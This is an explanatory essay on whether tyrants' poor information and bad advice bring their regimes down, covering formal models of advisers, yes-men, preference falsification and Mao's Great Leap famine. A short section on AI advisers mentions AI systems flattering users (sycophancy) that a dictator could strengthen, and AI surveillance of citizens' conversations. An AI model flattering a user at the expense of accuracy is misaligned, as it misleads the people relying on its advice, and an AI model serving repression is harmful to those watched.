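# Ruler incompetence as a limit on lasting tyranny, and what AI advisers would change

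## The claim that tyrants destroy themselves

A tyranny is a government whose subjects can neither remove their rulers nor hold them to account. An old argument holds that such governments eventually destroy themselves, because nobody dares to contradict the ruler and his mistakes go uncorrected until he makes one that his regime cannot survive. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach remarked in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2025) that warnings about personal rule go back at least to Machiavelli.

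George Orwell applied the idea to the dictatorships of his own time. In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), he criticized an American political theorist who had predicted a German victory in the Second World War and then, as the Red Army advanced, Soviet conquest of all Eurasia. Orwell observed that Burnham kept predicting that whatever was happening would continue, and attributed this partly to power worship, which makes whoever is winning look invincible. Orwell himself expected that the everlasting slave empire Burnham imagined would never be established or would not last, and that the Soviet regime would destroy itself as Nazism had. The Soviet Union did break up, but only forty-five years later, in 1991, and Stalin had died in office in 1953. Orwell's forecast was hard to prove wrong because it gave no date. The claim that tyrants destroy themselves becomes testable only when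 someone specifies how a ruler's mistakes would end his rule, and how often they do.

A tyrant can survive a serious blunder, and if he falls, another dictatorship can replace his. Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* names Tsar Nicholas II, who took Russia into the First World War, and Saddam Hussein, who invaded Kuwait, among the autocrats whose needless wars weakened or ended their regimes. Saddam lost his war in 1991 but ruled Iraq until an American-led invasion removed him in 2003. Nicholas lost his throne in 1917, and the Bolsheviks began their own dictatorship later that year.

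### The four links

Written out in full, the claim is a chain:

1. The ruler is badly informed, or judges badly.
2. His ignorance or bad judgement produces a self-inflicted catastrophe, meaning a famine, lost war, economic collapse or similar disaster that comes mainly from his own decisions, when a better option was available.
3. The catastrophe costs him power.
4. What follows is not another tyranny.

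Each link in the argument needs its own kind of evidence, because a strong case for one doesn't establish the next. Evidence on the ruler's ignorance comes from formal models of why an intelligent ruler might still end up with poor advisers, archives that record what particular rulers knew when they made decisions, and experiments on whether power makes people worse at taking advice.

Statistics across countries can partly test whether a ruler's ignorance leads to catastrophe. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared economic growth under different kinds of autocrat and found that countries grew more slowly where one man or a small elite held all the power. They also found signs of low private investment, so bad decisions are only one possible reason. Investors who fear that a ruler will seize their property may hold back even if he never blunders.

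To test the third link, we need to count what happened to rulers after disasters, including those who stayed in power. Histories of fallen dictators can't provide this count because they leave out rulers like Mao Zedong, who stayed in power after the famine of the Great Leap Forward. To test the last link, we need records of what kind of government replaced the rulers who fell.

### When the ruler goes and when tyranny ends

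People who say that a dictatorship "fell" may mean different things, which Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) distinguish in *New Data Set*, their record of autocracies. They define a regime by the basic formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. A ruler can fall while those rules survive. After Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from his inner circle, took over and the same group went on governing. A regime can also fall and give way to a new tyranny, as in Iran in 1979, when clerics replaced the Shah.

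Tyranny itself can also end. General Augusto Pinochet of Chile held a plebiscite on the future of his regime and lost. He was stunned and enraged, according to the political scientist Daniel Treisman in the magazine *Asterisk*. Chile then became a democracy.

The third outcome, democracy, is the rarest. Geddes and her co-authors studied the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. Only about 45% of leadership changes brought the regime down, and more than half of the regimes that broke down were replaced by another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. The figures include every kind of departure, not only those caused by blunders, so they give a base rate for the last link in the chain but don't directly test the whole chain.

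How long tyranny lasts also depends on what is measured. Autocratic leaders lasted about seven years on average before someone ousted them, while the median regime lasted fourteen. The median unbroken stretch of autocracy, which may contain several regimes in a row, lasted 23 or 28 years depending on the data set. Bolivia had three autocratic regimes between 1964 and 1971: a populist alliance of soldiers and civilians, then a junta of senior officers, then the personal rule of Colonel Hugo Banzer. The country had no democratic interval between them, but a count of fallen rulers would make tyranny there look fragile.

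Much depends on whether anyone inside the regime can restrain the ruler. In a **personalist regime**, one person or a very small circle decides without effective checks from a party, army or council. In an **institutionalised autocracy**, a party, military command or other body limits what the leader can do. Blattman and colleagues cite Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire and Saddam's Iraq as personalist regimes, and Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party and Singapore under the People's Action Party as institutionalised autocracies.

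The distinction depends little on whether the ruler is a military officer. Idi Amin was a general, but Geddes and colleagues class his Uganda as personalist because he shut most of the army out of decisions. To tell a strongman from the chairman of a junta, their coders checked, among other things, who controlled the security apparatus and whether the ruler had killed or jailed other officers. The distinction also doesn't measure harshness, since a ruling party can be as brutal as a single ruler.

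Countries also move between the two types. Blattman and his co-authors describe Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping as having systematically removed the checks on their own power. Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, argue that even a highly institutionalised autocracy can decay until nobody can stop a disastrous decision.

If unchecked rulers err more, the claim should hold best in personalist regimes. Its early steps may hold there. The yearly chance that a personalist leader is ousted is close to the yearly chance that the regime ends, and the two usually fall together. The last step, from the regime's fall to democracy, holds less well, because personalist regimes were the least likely of the main types to give way to democracy. Even after the Cold War, when democratisation became more common everywhere, only about half of personalist breakdowns led to democracy, compared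 with two in three for dominant-party regimes.

Part of the explanation may lie in how these rulers leave. About 69% of personalist leaders were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. A leader who expects that fate has little reason to negotiate. Coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions accounted for more than 80% of personalist collapses. Across all autocracies, fewer than one in five forced collapses produced a democracy, while nearly three-quarters of unforced ones did. Geddes and her co-authors caution that these figures are descriptive. The conditions that let one man take over a state might also prevent democracy after he falls.

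### The dictator's dilemma

The standard explanation for how a ruler with spies everywhere can be badly informed is the **dictator's dilemma**. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so he cannot know how much support he has or how his policies are working. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named the problem in "The Dictator's Dilemma", a chapter of his book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). He illustrates it with the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly, so Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

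Wintrobe inferred that if fear hides discontent, a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the premise but uses a small formal model to question the conclusion.

In the model a popular ruler always sees signs of support. An unpopular one sees them too with some probability *q*, which rises with repression. If *p* is the chance that he was popular to begin with, then the chance that he is popular once the crowd has cheered is

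*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular. People always cheer a popular ruler, and *q* is the chance that they cheer an unpopular one out of fear. Without repression, *q* is zero and cheering proves that he is popular. If *q* is one half, cheering raises the chance that he is popular to 57%. As *q* approaches one, that chance falls back towards 40%, and he learns less and less from the applause.

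The tyrant must then either call out his security forces, which has drawbacks and may be unnecessary, or hold back and perhaps lose everything. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania held back. In late 1989 he addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He evidently expected the usual support, but the crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

But repression also makes it easier for a ruler to call out the troops. In the model's harshest regimes, he does so no matter what the crowd is shouting, and he survives without knowing what his subjects think. The opposition, which also has to guess what they think, does not challenge him.

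So a ruler can be badly informed and still be secure. But the model assumes that calling out the security forces always works, whereas real soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. It also covers only the half of the dilemma that concerns the ruler's popularity. Police can hold down a crowd whose mood he has misread, but they can't help when he believes a false harvest report or wildly underestimates a neighbour's army, and mistakes of that sort are more likely to lead to a famine or a lost war.

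The dilemma arises under parties and juntas as well as in personalist regimes, since they frighten people too. Blattman and colleagues suggest that it does more damage where the ruler decides alone or in a small group. They add that such rulers may also prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones, so even an honest report may come from someone who has misunderstood the facts.

### Ignorance, miscalculation and harmful aims

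Bad information is only one cause of disasters under tyrants, and how much an adviser could help depends on the cause. In an **error of information**, the ruler lacks facts that somebody else in the country has. For example, there were people who knew that Ceaușescu was unpopular but were afraid to mention it.

In an **error of calculation**, the ruler has the facts he needs and still chooses badly. As protest spread through Paris in 1848, King Louis Philippe asked Adolphe Thiers to form a government. Thiers begged him to extend the vote from about 0.5% of the population to 0.8%, but the king refused and soon fled to England in disguise. Treisman, who tells the story, thinks the concession would probably have calmed the protests.

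Harmful aims are a different problem, because a ruler who pursues them may be making no mistake. Treisman defines a mistake as a choice that serves the ruler's own goals less well than another open to him. If a ruler wants his regime to survive, he makes a mistake if he chooses a course with a 10% chance of survival over one with a 20% chance. He doesn't make a mistake if he takes the best odds and loses, or if he gives up some security for an aim he values more.

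By this standard, a war that ruins a country can be a sound decision for the ruler who ordered it. Blattman and his co-authors point out that an unchecked ruler arguably feels fewer of a war's losses and may keep more of its gains. The same is true of a famine if he cares about grain exports or ideology and the starving cannot threaten him.

Better advice helps most with missing facts, provided the adviser can learn them without relying on frightened officials. It helps with miscalculation only if the ruler will listen. When the ruler's aims are harmful, better advice does not help the population and may make things worse, since a well-advised tyrant gets more of what he wants. Real cases are often hard to classify. A ruler who invades a neighbour may have underestimated the resistance and also cared little how many of his own soldiers would die, and a good adviser could have corrected only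 the underestimate.

### Where AI comes in

Artificial intelligence affects this chain in more than one place. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes several in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that present-day autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that those people often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. An AI-enabled autocracy would have no such limit. This point about obedience matters mostly for the third link, because a ruler whose weapons need no soldiers could survive a catastrophe that would have turned his army against him.

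Amodei also imagines AI as a strategist, a "virtual Bismarck" that would advise a government on diplomacy, war and economic policy. This bears on the first link, because a human adviser has reason to fear the ruler, and the ruler has reason to fear an able adviser who might want his job. An AI has no family to threaten and no claim to the throne, so a dictator could in principle keep a brilliant one and hear the truth from it. It is less certain that he would act on what he heard, given that Kaiser Wilhelm II forced the real Bismarck out in 1890.

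An AI adviser might also flatter the dictator. AI systems tend to agree with their users at the expense of accuracy, which is known as sycophancy, and a dictator could order his engineers to strengthen this tendency. The AI might also lack accurate information about public feeling. In their account of the dictator's dilemma, Gehlbach and colleagues note that people in a repressive country may guard their words even with old acquaintances. The dilemma could persist even if, as Amodei expects, a powerful enough AI could read billions of conversations, gauge public feeling and find disloyalty as it forms, because people would have more reason to guard their words once they knew that AI was monitoring them.

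## Formal models of why rulers get bad advice

Dictators are often badly informed, even though they can pay their advisers lavishly and kill those who lie to them. Political economists have used formal models to explain why. These models are simplified games in which a few players each pursue their own interests, and economists work out mathematically what the players will do. The models usually assume that the ruler reasons perfectly. If he still ends up misinformed, the cause is his position, and a cleverer tyrant would have the same problem.

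One explanation is the **loyalty-competence trade-off**. A ruler must choose between able subordinates, who could betray him more effectively, and less able ones, who are safer but advise him worse. Gehlbach credits the first model of this trade-off in autocracies to Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, who published "Dictators and Their Viziers" in 2011. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called it a "toy model" and compared it to the models of the atom in school physics, which give a rough idea of how something works but are a poor basis for precise forecasts. The March 2026 version of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* contains the pair's newer model of rulers in a series of power struggles, and the same caution applies to it.

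### An adviser who might change sides

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler faces a challenger. The ruler is vulnerable with probability *q*, and otherwise he is safe whatever he does. He can take a precaution, which lowers his payoff but always saves him, or he can do nothing. The small extension of the vote that Thiers urged on Louis Philippe would be such a precaution. The ruler falls only if he is vulnerable and does nothing.

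The ruler can't see whether he is vulnerable, so he hires an adviser to find out. Accuracy, θ, is the chance that the adviser reads the situation correctly. It ranges from one half, which is no better than a coin toss, to one, which is certainty. The ruler can choose an adviser of any accuracy, but he can't observe *R*, the reward the challenger would give the adviser for helping to overthrow the ruler.

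An adviser who thinks the ruler is safe has no reason to lie, but one who sees danger may have one. If he reports the danger, the ruler takes the precaution, survives and pays him a wage *w*. If he says that all is well, the ruler does nothing. If the danger was real, the ruler then falls and the adviser collects *R*. If the adviser had misread the situation, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and inflicts a punishment π.

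So before he lies, the adviser has to ask how likely he is to be right. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the danger he sees is real:

*q*θ / (*q*θ + (1 − *q*)(1 − θ)).

When he weighs the reward against the wage and the punishment, he betrays the ruler only if *R* is larger than a threshold:

*R∗*(θ) = *w* + ((1 − *q*)(1 − θ) / (*q*θ)) × (*w* + π).

The fraction in the middle is the odds that the alarm is false. An able adviser raises few false alarms, so the fraction is small and a modest bribe is enough to make him betray the ruler. If he is never wrong, the fraction is zero and the punishment drops out of the formula, because however cruel the ruler is, he can't deter an adviser who knows the ruler won't survive to punish him.

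The ruler can therefore fall in two ways. His adviser may see the danger and hide it, or may honestly miss it. If *F*(*R∗*) is the chance that the challenger's offer is too small to tempt the adviser, the ruler's total chance of losing power is

*p*(θ) = *q*θ(1 − *F*(*R∗*(θ))) + *q*(1 − θ).

The first term is betrayal and the second is honest error. As the adviser gets better, honest error shrinks and betrayal grows.

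### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Egorov and Sonin. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 30% of the time, the wage is 1, the punishment is 2, and the challenger's offers follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so small offers are more common than large ones.

| Adviser's accuracy (θ) | Chance that an alarm is real | Bribe needed (*R∗*) | Ruler falls through honest error | Ruler falls through betrayal | Total chance of falling |
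|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 39% | 5.67 | 12.0% | 0.1% | 12.1% |
| 0.85 | 71% | 2.24 | 4.5% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

A perfectly informed adviser is nearly as dangerous to a ruler as one who does little better than guess. The poorly informed adviser almost never betrays the ruler, because he doesn't trust his own judgment enough to take the risk. The perfectly informed one makes no mistakes, but he betrays the ruler more than a third of the time that he sees danger. A ruler who cared only about surviving the challenge would choose an adviser with an accuracy of about 0.85.

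Raising the punishment from 2 to 10 lowers the risk from 7.2% to 4.6% with the second adviser but leaves it at 11.0% with the perfect adviser.

An accurate adviser also saves the ruler money. A poor adviser raises many false alarms, and the ruler pays for a precaution each time. With the weakest adviser in the table, the ruler takes precautions 46% of the time, although he is in danger only 30% of the time. With the perfect adviser, he takes them 19% of the time. A ruler who doesn't greatly mind losing office will therefore accept some extra risk of betrayal to get a more competent adviser. If losing office means death, he will worry less about the expense and more about loyalty. Egorov and Sonin prove the general result that the higher the stakes for the ruler, the less competent the adviser he picks.

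### How repression raises the stakes

The stakes depend on what rulers have done to their rivals. In the full model, the winner of each power struggle decides whether to execute the loser. An execution gives the ruler some peace, because a new challenger may take a while to appear. It also gives him a reputation that he can never lose.

That reputation endangers the ruler if a rival later defeats him. A ruler who has killed before has no good name left to protect, so he will kill again whenever he wins. The rival knows this and can't safely let him live, unless the ruler is likely to die soon anyway. Once he has executed someone, the ruler can therefore expect to be killed if he loses office, so he chooses a safer and less able adviser.

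Rulers can avoid this trap if each winner spares the loser and expects the same mercy in return. Egorov and Sonin point to nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held the office more than once and General Santa Anna came back at least five times. But the model always has an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone, in which every winner kills the loser. A ruler who expects to be killed if he loses, however he has behaved, gains nothing by sparing his rivals. Mercy is possible under a wider range of conditions when execution is worse relative to ordinary loss of office, and when killing rivals does less to prevent new challenges.

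Once the killing has started, it can stop only in some versions of the game. In those, it stops when someone with a record of repression dies naturally and leaves two contenders who have no such record. Egorov made a looser version of this point to Kellogg Insight, arguing that autocracies with long periods of stable rule usually prevent one person from holding power for too long. He said China had been "resetting the clock" by replacing its presidents after about a decade, until Xi Jinping removed the term limits.

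In the model, the ruler's choice of adviser gets worse when repression enters the contest, then stays at that level for as long as either contender has a record of repression. This decline is more abrupt than Egorov's remark that things in autocracies "tend to go downhill" suggests. Long-serving rulers get worse advice mainly because they have had more occasions to start killing.

A council chosen by the ruler improves the advice he gets, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop him. Two advisers can pool what they know, and each will hesitate to betray the ruler if he isn't sure that the other will join him, so the ruler can risk appointing abler people. But he still picks worse ones when he has more at stake, which is how Egorov and Sonin explain bad decisions in states with plenty of committees and professional staff.

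### Are fatal mistakes more likely?

Egorov and Sonin conclude that repression ultimately makes a fatal mistake more likely, but this doesn't follow from their equations if a fatal mistake means one that makes the ruler lose a power struggle. The ruler chooses his adviser by balancing the risk of losing power against the burden of precautions. When losing power becomes worse for him, he puts more weight on avoiding it. The adviser he then chooses may be less competent, but cannot leave him more likely to lose power, because otherwise he would have kept the old one.

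Taken literally, the model describes a tyrant who gets worse advice and lasts longer when he has more to lose, as the invented numbers from the table illustrate. If losing power would be four times as bad for the ruler as taking a precaution, his best choice is an adviser with an accuracy of about 0.92, and he loses 7.9% of power struggles. If it would be eight times as bad, he chooses an adviser with an accuracy of about 0.89 and loses only 7.4%. Honest errors then bring him down in 3.4% of struggles instead of 2.4%, but betrayals fall from 5.5% to 4.0%. He also faces fewer challengers because he has been killing them.

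Egorov and Sonin's explanation of disasters depends on a further step, which they argue in words rather than model formally. The same advisers also handle questions that give nobody a chance to betray the ruler, such as whether a foreign war would go well. On those questions, only an adviser's accuracy matters. If advisers are as accurate on these questions as on the others, the switch from 0.92 to 0.89 accuracy raises the rate of wrong answers from 8% to about 11%. Egorov and Sonin explicitly attribute the disasters they have in mind, such as Nicholas II's entry into the First World War, to inner circles that failed to warn the ruler, not to treason.

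That step is plausible, since an adviser chosen because he can't tell when a regime is in danger may also be bad at judging foreign armies. But we can't tell from the equations how often such errors occur or how many of them a regime survives. The model is most useful for explaining why the ruler is badly informed. It gives weaker support to the claim that his ignorance leads to catastrophe, and none to the claim that tyranny then ends, because when a ruler falls in the repressive equilibrium, the winner executes him and rules in the same way.

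### Which rivals make competence safe

An adviser's price for staying loyal depends on what he could expect from the other side, so a ruler should be able to trust able people when the other side would give them nothing. Jack Paine applies a version of this idea to armies in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. An army can betray a dictator by staging a coup or by standing aside during a rebellion. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because they might stand aside. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little motive to save the dictator. But if a radical movement threatens everyone in the regime, its victory would destroy the officers along with the ruler, so they fight for him and he can safely employ competent ones.

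If Paine is right, the quality of a tyrant's subordinates depends partly on his enemies. He has a reason to promote incompetent people when a moderate opposition promises to keep his generals in their posts, and a reason to promote talented people when revolutionaries promise to shoot the generals.

Other models change the choices open to the subordinate or the ruler. In Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), subordinates consider their prospects elsewhere when choosing how loyal to be, and also carry out a separate task such as economic policy. Egorov and Sonin mention a model by McMahon and Slantchev in which the ruler appoints the most competent general available and keeps him harmless by giving him too little money. The ruler then has good advice, but may still lose a war because his army is poorly equipped.

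### Advisers who want to please

The loyal adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model gives his honest assessment, but that assessment is unreliable. A **yes-man** instead reports what he thinks his superior already believes, because his superior judges him by whether they agree. He may be competent, and he need not have any dealings with the opposition.

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explained this behaviour in ordinary firms. The economist Robin Hanson sets out the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to estimate some quantity. He has a rough estimate of his own, and an employee can get a better one by working hard. The boss wants to reward hard work, but nobody will ever learn the true answer, so he can only check how close the employee's estimate is to his own.

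Suppose the quantity is the size of a harvest, and the official has surveyed the fields and thinks it will be 60 million tonnes. If he doesn't know what the boss believes, he does best to report that figure honestly, because both men are estimating the same harvest and his own estimate is his best guess at what the boss will say. If he learns that the boss expects 100 million, he does better to report 100 million. The boss then hears his own opinion repeated and may take it for confirmation. The official will also start spending his time finding out what the boss thinks, because he gains more from that than from surveying fields.

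The boss in this example creates yes-men by paying for performance that he can judge only against his own beliefs, even though he is neither cruel nor vain. Prendergast found that a firm might do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. A ruler could likewise make it matter less to his officials whether he likes their reports, but he would lose a way to make them work.

Prendergast also found that the pressure to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. If that holds in governments, personal rule could be partly a result of bad advice as well as a cause of it. A ruler whose officials tell him only what he already thinks has little reason to leave decisions to them.

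Some economists think the problem is easier to solve. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and the truth out of an employee. Such a contract works only if the employee can rely on it, which is harder to imagine in a dictatorship. No court will hold a tyrant to his promise, so an official who has been promised a reward for bad news has to guess how the ruler will react to it.

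Another reply, Walter Block's *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (2001), suggests that governments suffer more from yes-men than firms do, because a firm full of yes-men loses money and tends to go bankrupt, while the market doesn't automatically correct a government. Block was defending markets, and firms can go wrong for years before they fail. But his point fits Prendergast's model, in which subordinates benefit from conforming because the boss can check their reports only against his own opinion. A dictator who has closed the newspapers and frightened the statisticians has put himself in that position. He is likely to get the most flattery on questions that events will settle too late, such as how hard a neighbouring country would fight.

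Hanson's own objection is that the model doesn't match how real bosses behave. A boss who wanted independent estimates would hide his opinion until the last moment and keep his subordinates from comparing notes. Bosses with yes-men usually let everyone know what they think. Hanson suggests that they may want to show dominance, or that they may have superiors who will think less of them if their staff disagree with them. A tyrant has no superior, so the first reason probably fits him better. If he announces his views to display his power, he is giving up information to get obedience, and a better pay scheme wouldn't change that.

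Subordinates don't always conform. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu describe people who defy instructions to seem talented, since others assume that only someone with good information of his own would dare to disagree. In a company, this defiance could offset some of the flattery. It is a poor strategy under the kind of ruler Egorov and Sonin describe, who sees talented subordinates as a threat and so gives able officials a reason to look stupid.

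### When nobody knows what the public thinks

Both kinds of model assume that someone near the ruler could find out the truth. That may be false about how much support the regime has, because people hide their real views in public. The economist Timur Kuran called this **preference falsification**. Kuran (1989) argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to conceal it as long as the opposition looks weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak.

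An invented example shows why even an excellent adviser could fail to foresee a mass protest. Ten people in a town dislike the government. The first will protest whatever anyone else does. The second and third will each join once two people are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first person protests and nobody joins him. Suppose the second person then becomes slightly braver and is willing to join a single protester. That makes two protesters, so the third joins, then the fourth, and so on until all ten are protesting.

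Before the protest spread, an informer would have counted one protester and nine quiet citizens in both situations. To tell the situations apart, he would have needed to know how many others had to be protesting before each person would join, and those people might not have known this themselves. This is why Kuran thinks a government that looks unshakeable can collapse after a trivial event, and why the collapse seems inevitable afterwards, when people reveal the grievances they had hidden.

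Kuran's article on the revolutions of 1989, *Now out of Never*, adds that East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. The revolutions surprised leaders, participants and outside observers. A regime's enemies can be as bad at foreseeing its fall as its police are. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran recalled that weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would not live to see the great revolution.

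Preference falsification can lengthen a tyranny or shorten it. It protects the ruler while it lasts, because people who privately despise him think they are alone, but when it breaks down, it does so too fast for him to respond. Kuran's main point is that nobody can know in advance when that will happen, so his theory offers little help to anyone who wants to predict, as Orwell did, that a particular regime will destroy itself.

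### What the models leave out

These models show that a rational ruler can end up misinformed because of choices that were sensible for him at the time. They don't show how common this is. Nobody has measured the chance that a given dictator is vulnerable or how large a bribe would turn his chief of intelligence against him, so the models can't be used to forecast events in a real country. Egorov and Sonin accept that a model with only a few players gives everyone else no role, and they cite a scathing critique of such work by the political scientist Adam Przeworski.

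The ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model wants to hold power and stay alive, is not swayed by vanity, and always follows the advice he has paid for. Yet they report that before invading Ukraine, Putin ignored military and foreign-policy experts unless they fully supported the war. Better advisers would not correct that miscalculation.

The models also leave out ideology. A ruler may believe in a theory of farming or of history so firmly that no report would change his mind. Ideology could also worsen the problem of yes-men, because officials can read a doctrinaire ruler's beliefs in the newspaper, while the employee in Prendergast's model has to work to discover what his boss believes.

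Finally, each model has one adviser, or at most a few, who speak directly to the ruler. In practice, information reaches a ruler through a hierarchy. Suppose that news of a failed harvest must pass through five officials and that each passes it on honestly 80% of the time. The news will reach the ruler only about a third of the time. A ruler with able and truthful ministers could still know very little, because the ministers would be repeating what their subordinates had told them.

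Some rulers don't follow the pattern. Egorov and Sonin concede that Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, brought in competent technocrats late in his rule, and that the technocrats' reforms of 1957–59 laid the foundation for the country's economic boom. But they say repression had fallen drastically by then, which they consider consistent with their theory.

It fits the general idea that rulers with less to fear can tolerate abler people, but it doesn't fit the model. In the model, a ruler who has repressed his opponents can never recover his reputation, so Franco's stakes should have stayed high however gentle he later became. Perhaps reputations do fade, or perhaps the trade-off applies mostly to posts from which someone could overthrow the government. An economist who reforms the exchange rate has no troops, so a dictator may be able to appoint a very capable one while keeping less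 able people in charge of the army and the secret police.

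## Disasters that rulers survived

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to make China a rich industrial power within a few years. It led to the deadliest famine on record, yet Mao still headed the Communist Party when he died in 1976.

When the Great Leap Forward began, officials had just learned to keep quiet. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party, disliked what he heard, and punished the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. The party branded nearly half a million people as rightists, according to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025). In the 83 counties whose published histories give a breakdown, government officials made up, on average, about 60% of the victims.

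### Harvests on paper

When Mao called for a leap in grain output, local officials competed to announce record yields, a practice they called "launching satellites". The party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, celebrated the records in hundreds of articles. According to estimates cited by He and Wu, the reported national harvest exceeded the real one by 88% in 1958 and by 59% in 1959. Corrected statistics put the 1958 harvest at about 200 million tonnes, so the reported figure was about 375 million.

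The lies killed people because the state based its grain quotas on them. It demanded 80 to 90% of the grain a collective farm supposedly had left after feeding itself. Suppose a farm harvests 100 tonnes and needs 70 to feed itself. If its leader reports the truth, the state takes 80% of the 30-tonne surplus, and the farm keeps 76 tonnes. If he claims 150 tonnes, the state takes 80% of an 80-tonne surplus, and the farm keeps 36.

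An official who couldn't fill his quota had to admit the shortfall or blame someone else. Many accused the peasants of hiding grain, ransacked their homes and cut off their rations. Beijing had some reason to distrust reports of shortage, because village leaders had often hidden part of the harvest in earlier years.

The leadership also based its plans on food that didn't exist. It moved land from grain to cotton and other cash crops, sent farm workers into industry and sped up grain exports. Beijing expected the state granaries to hold 25 million tonnes in 1960, but they held about 6 million.

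### The warning at Lushan

In April 1959 Mao read a report that about 25 million people in fifteen provinces had too little to eat, and he had it rushed to the provincial leaders. He also told local officials to ignore impossible targets and report what they had really grown.

In July the leadership met at Lushan, a mountain resort. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Leap's exaggerations and waste. Mao circulated the letter, treated it as an attack on the party's policy, and replaced Peng with Lin Biao, a more compliant general. At least one other critic, the party philosopher Yang Xianzhen, held similar views. According to Schoenhals (2008), in *Yang Xianzhen's Critique of the Great Leap Forward*, Kang Sheng, a counter-intelligence veteran close to Mao, reportedly spoke of the two men as "One soldier" and "One civilian" whose criticisms were in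 harmony.

Peng spoke up before the state collected grain in October and November 1959. Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, describe Peng as the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine. They argue that if the other leaders had believed him, the state could have taken less grain in autumn 1959 and reduced the number of deaths.

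Instead, Mao renewed the drive and began hunting for "right opportunists", meaning people who thought like Peng. In Anhui, one of the worst-hit provinces, the deputy governor Zhang Kaifan had heard rumours of famine and objected to the provincial leader's policies. Mao named him as a member of Peng's clique, and the provincial party purged him.

Mao had also weakened the institutions that might have corrected him. He cut meetings of the party's Standing Committee, the small group that made nearly all decisions about grain, from twice a week to six times a year. The purges of 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who could have produced honest figures.

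The government didn't respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when most of the victims were already dead or dying. It sent city workers back to the fields, let families cook at home and grow some of their own food again, and sometimes ignored the black market. In 1961 it shipped large amounts of grain to the countryside and began importing more grain than it exported. The state's share of the harvest fell from a peak of nearly 30% to about 10% by 1965.

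### How many people died

Most estimates of the death toll from China's Great Leap Forward famine fall between about 15 and 45 million. Meng and colleagues cite the demographer Ansley Coale for 16.5 million, Judith Banister for 30 million and the historian Frank Dikötter for 45 million. Coale later raised his estimate to 27 million.

Demographers estimate the famine's death toll from censuses and death registers, but Chinese villages left many deaths unregistered even in good years. They have to guess how many deaths are missing from the records, then subtract those that would have happened without the famine. China had roughly 660 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimate for a three-year famine by about two million. Some estimates also include 1958 or 1962.

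Dikötter worked from party archives and included people whom officials beat or worked to death. The sociologist Andrew Walder objects that data on the population's age structure don't support so high a total. At the other extreme, the mathematician Sun Jingxian argues that most of the missing people were migrants who failed to register, and arrives at fewer than four million deaths, far below what most demographers find.

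### Ambition, fear and fixed quotas

Some provinces suffered much more than others, which lets researchers test explanations. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, looked at the careers of provincial leaders. Some were full members of the party's Central Committee, and others were alternates, with less status and fewer privileges. Above both groups was the Politburo, which had about twenty members. Most of them had founded the party or fought in its guerrilla wars, and outsiders could rarely join (Farley 2011, *Displays of Loyalty…*). A full member therefore had little left to gain, while an alternate could still hope for full membership.

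Kung and Chen found that alternates took more grain than full members did. The alternates' excess procurement ratio was about 3% higher, which corresponded to about 1.1 extra deaths per thousand people. Kung and Chen calculated that political rank explained 16.83% of the excess death rate. Like yes-men, the alternates competed to tell Mao what he wanted to hear, but they also competed to deliver what he wanted.

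This result is now in doubt. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the article may contain misreported statistical models and wrongly compiled indicators, which would make its main findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available, so nobody can rerun the analysis to check.

*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) made a narrower comparison, between leaders ranked just above and just below the line separating full members from alternates. These leaders should be similar in most other ways. Kung found a gap in grain collection between them three times as large as the average gap between full members and alternates. But China had only about two dozen provinces, so few provincial leaders could have been near the line.

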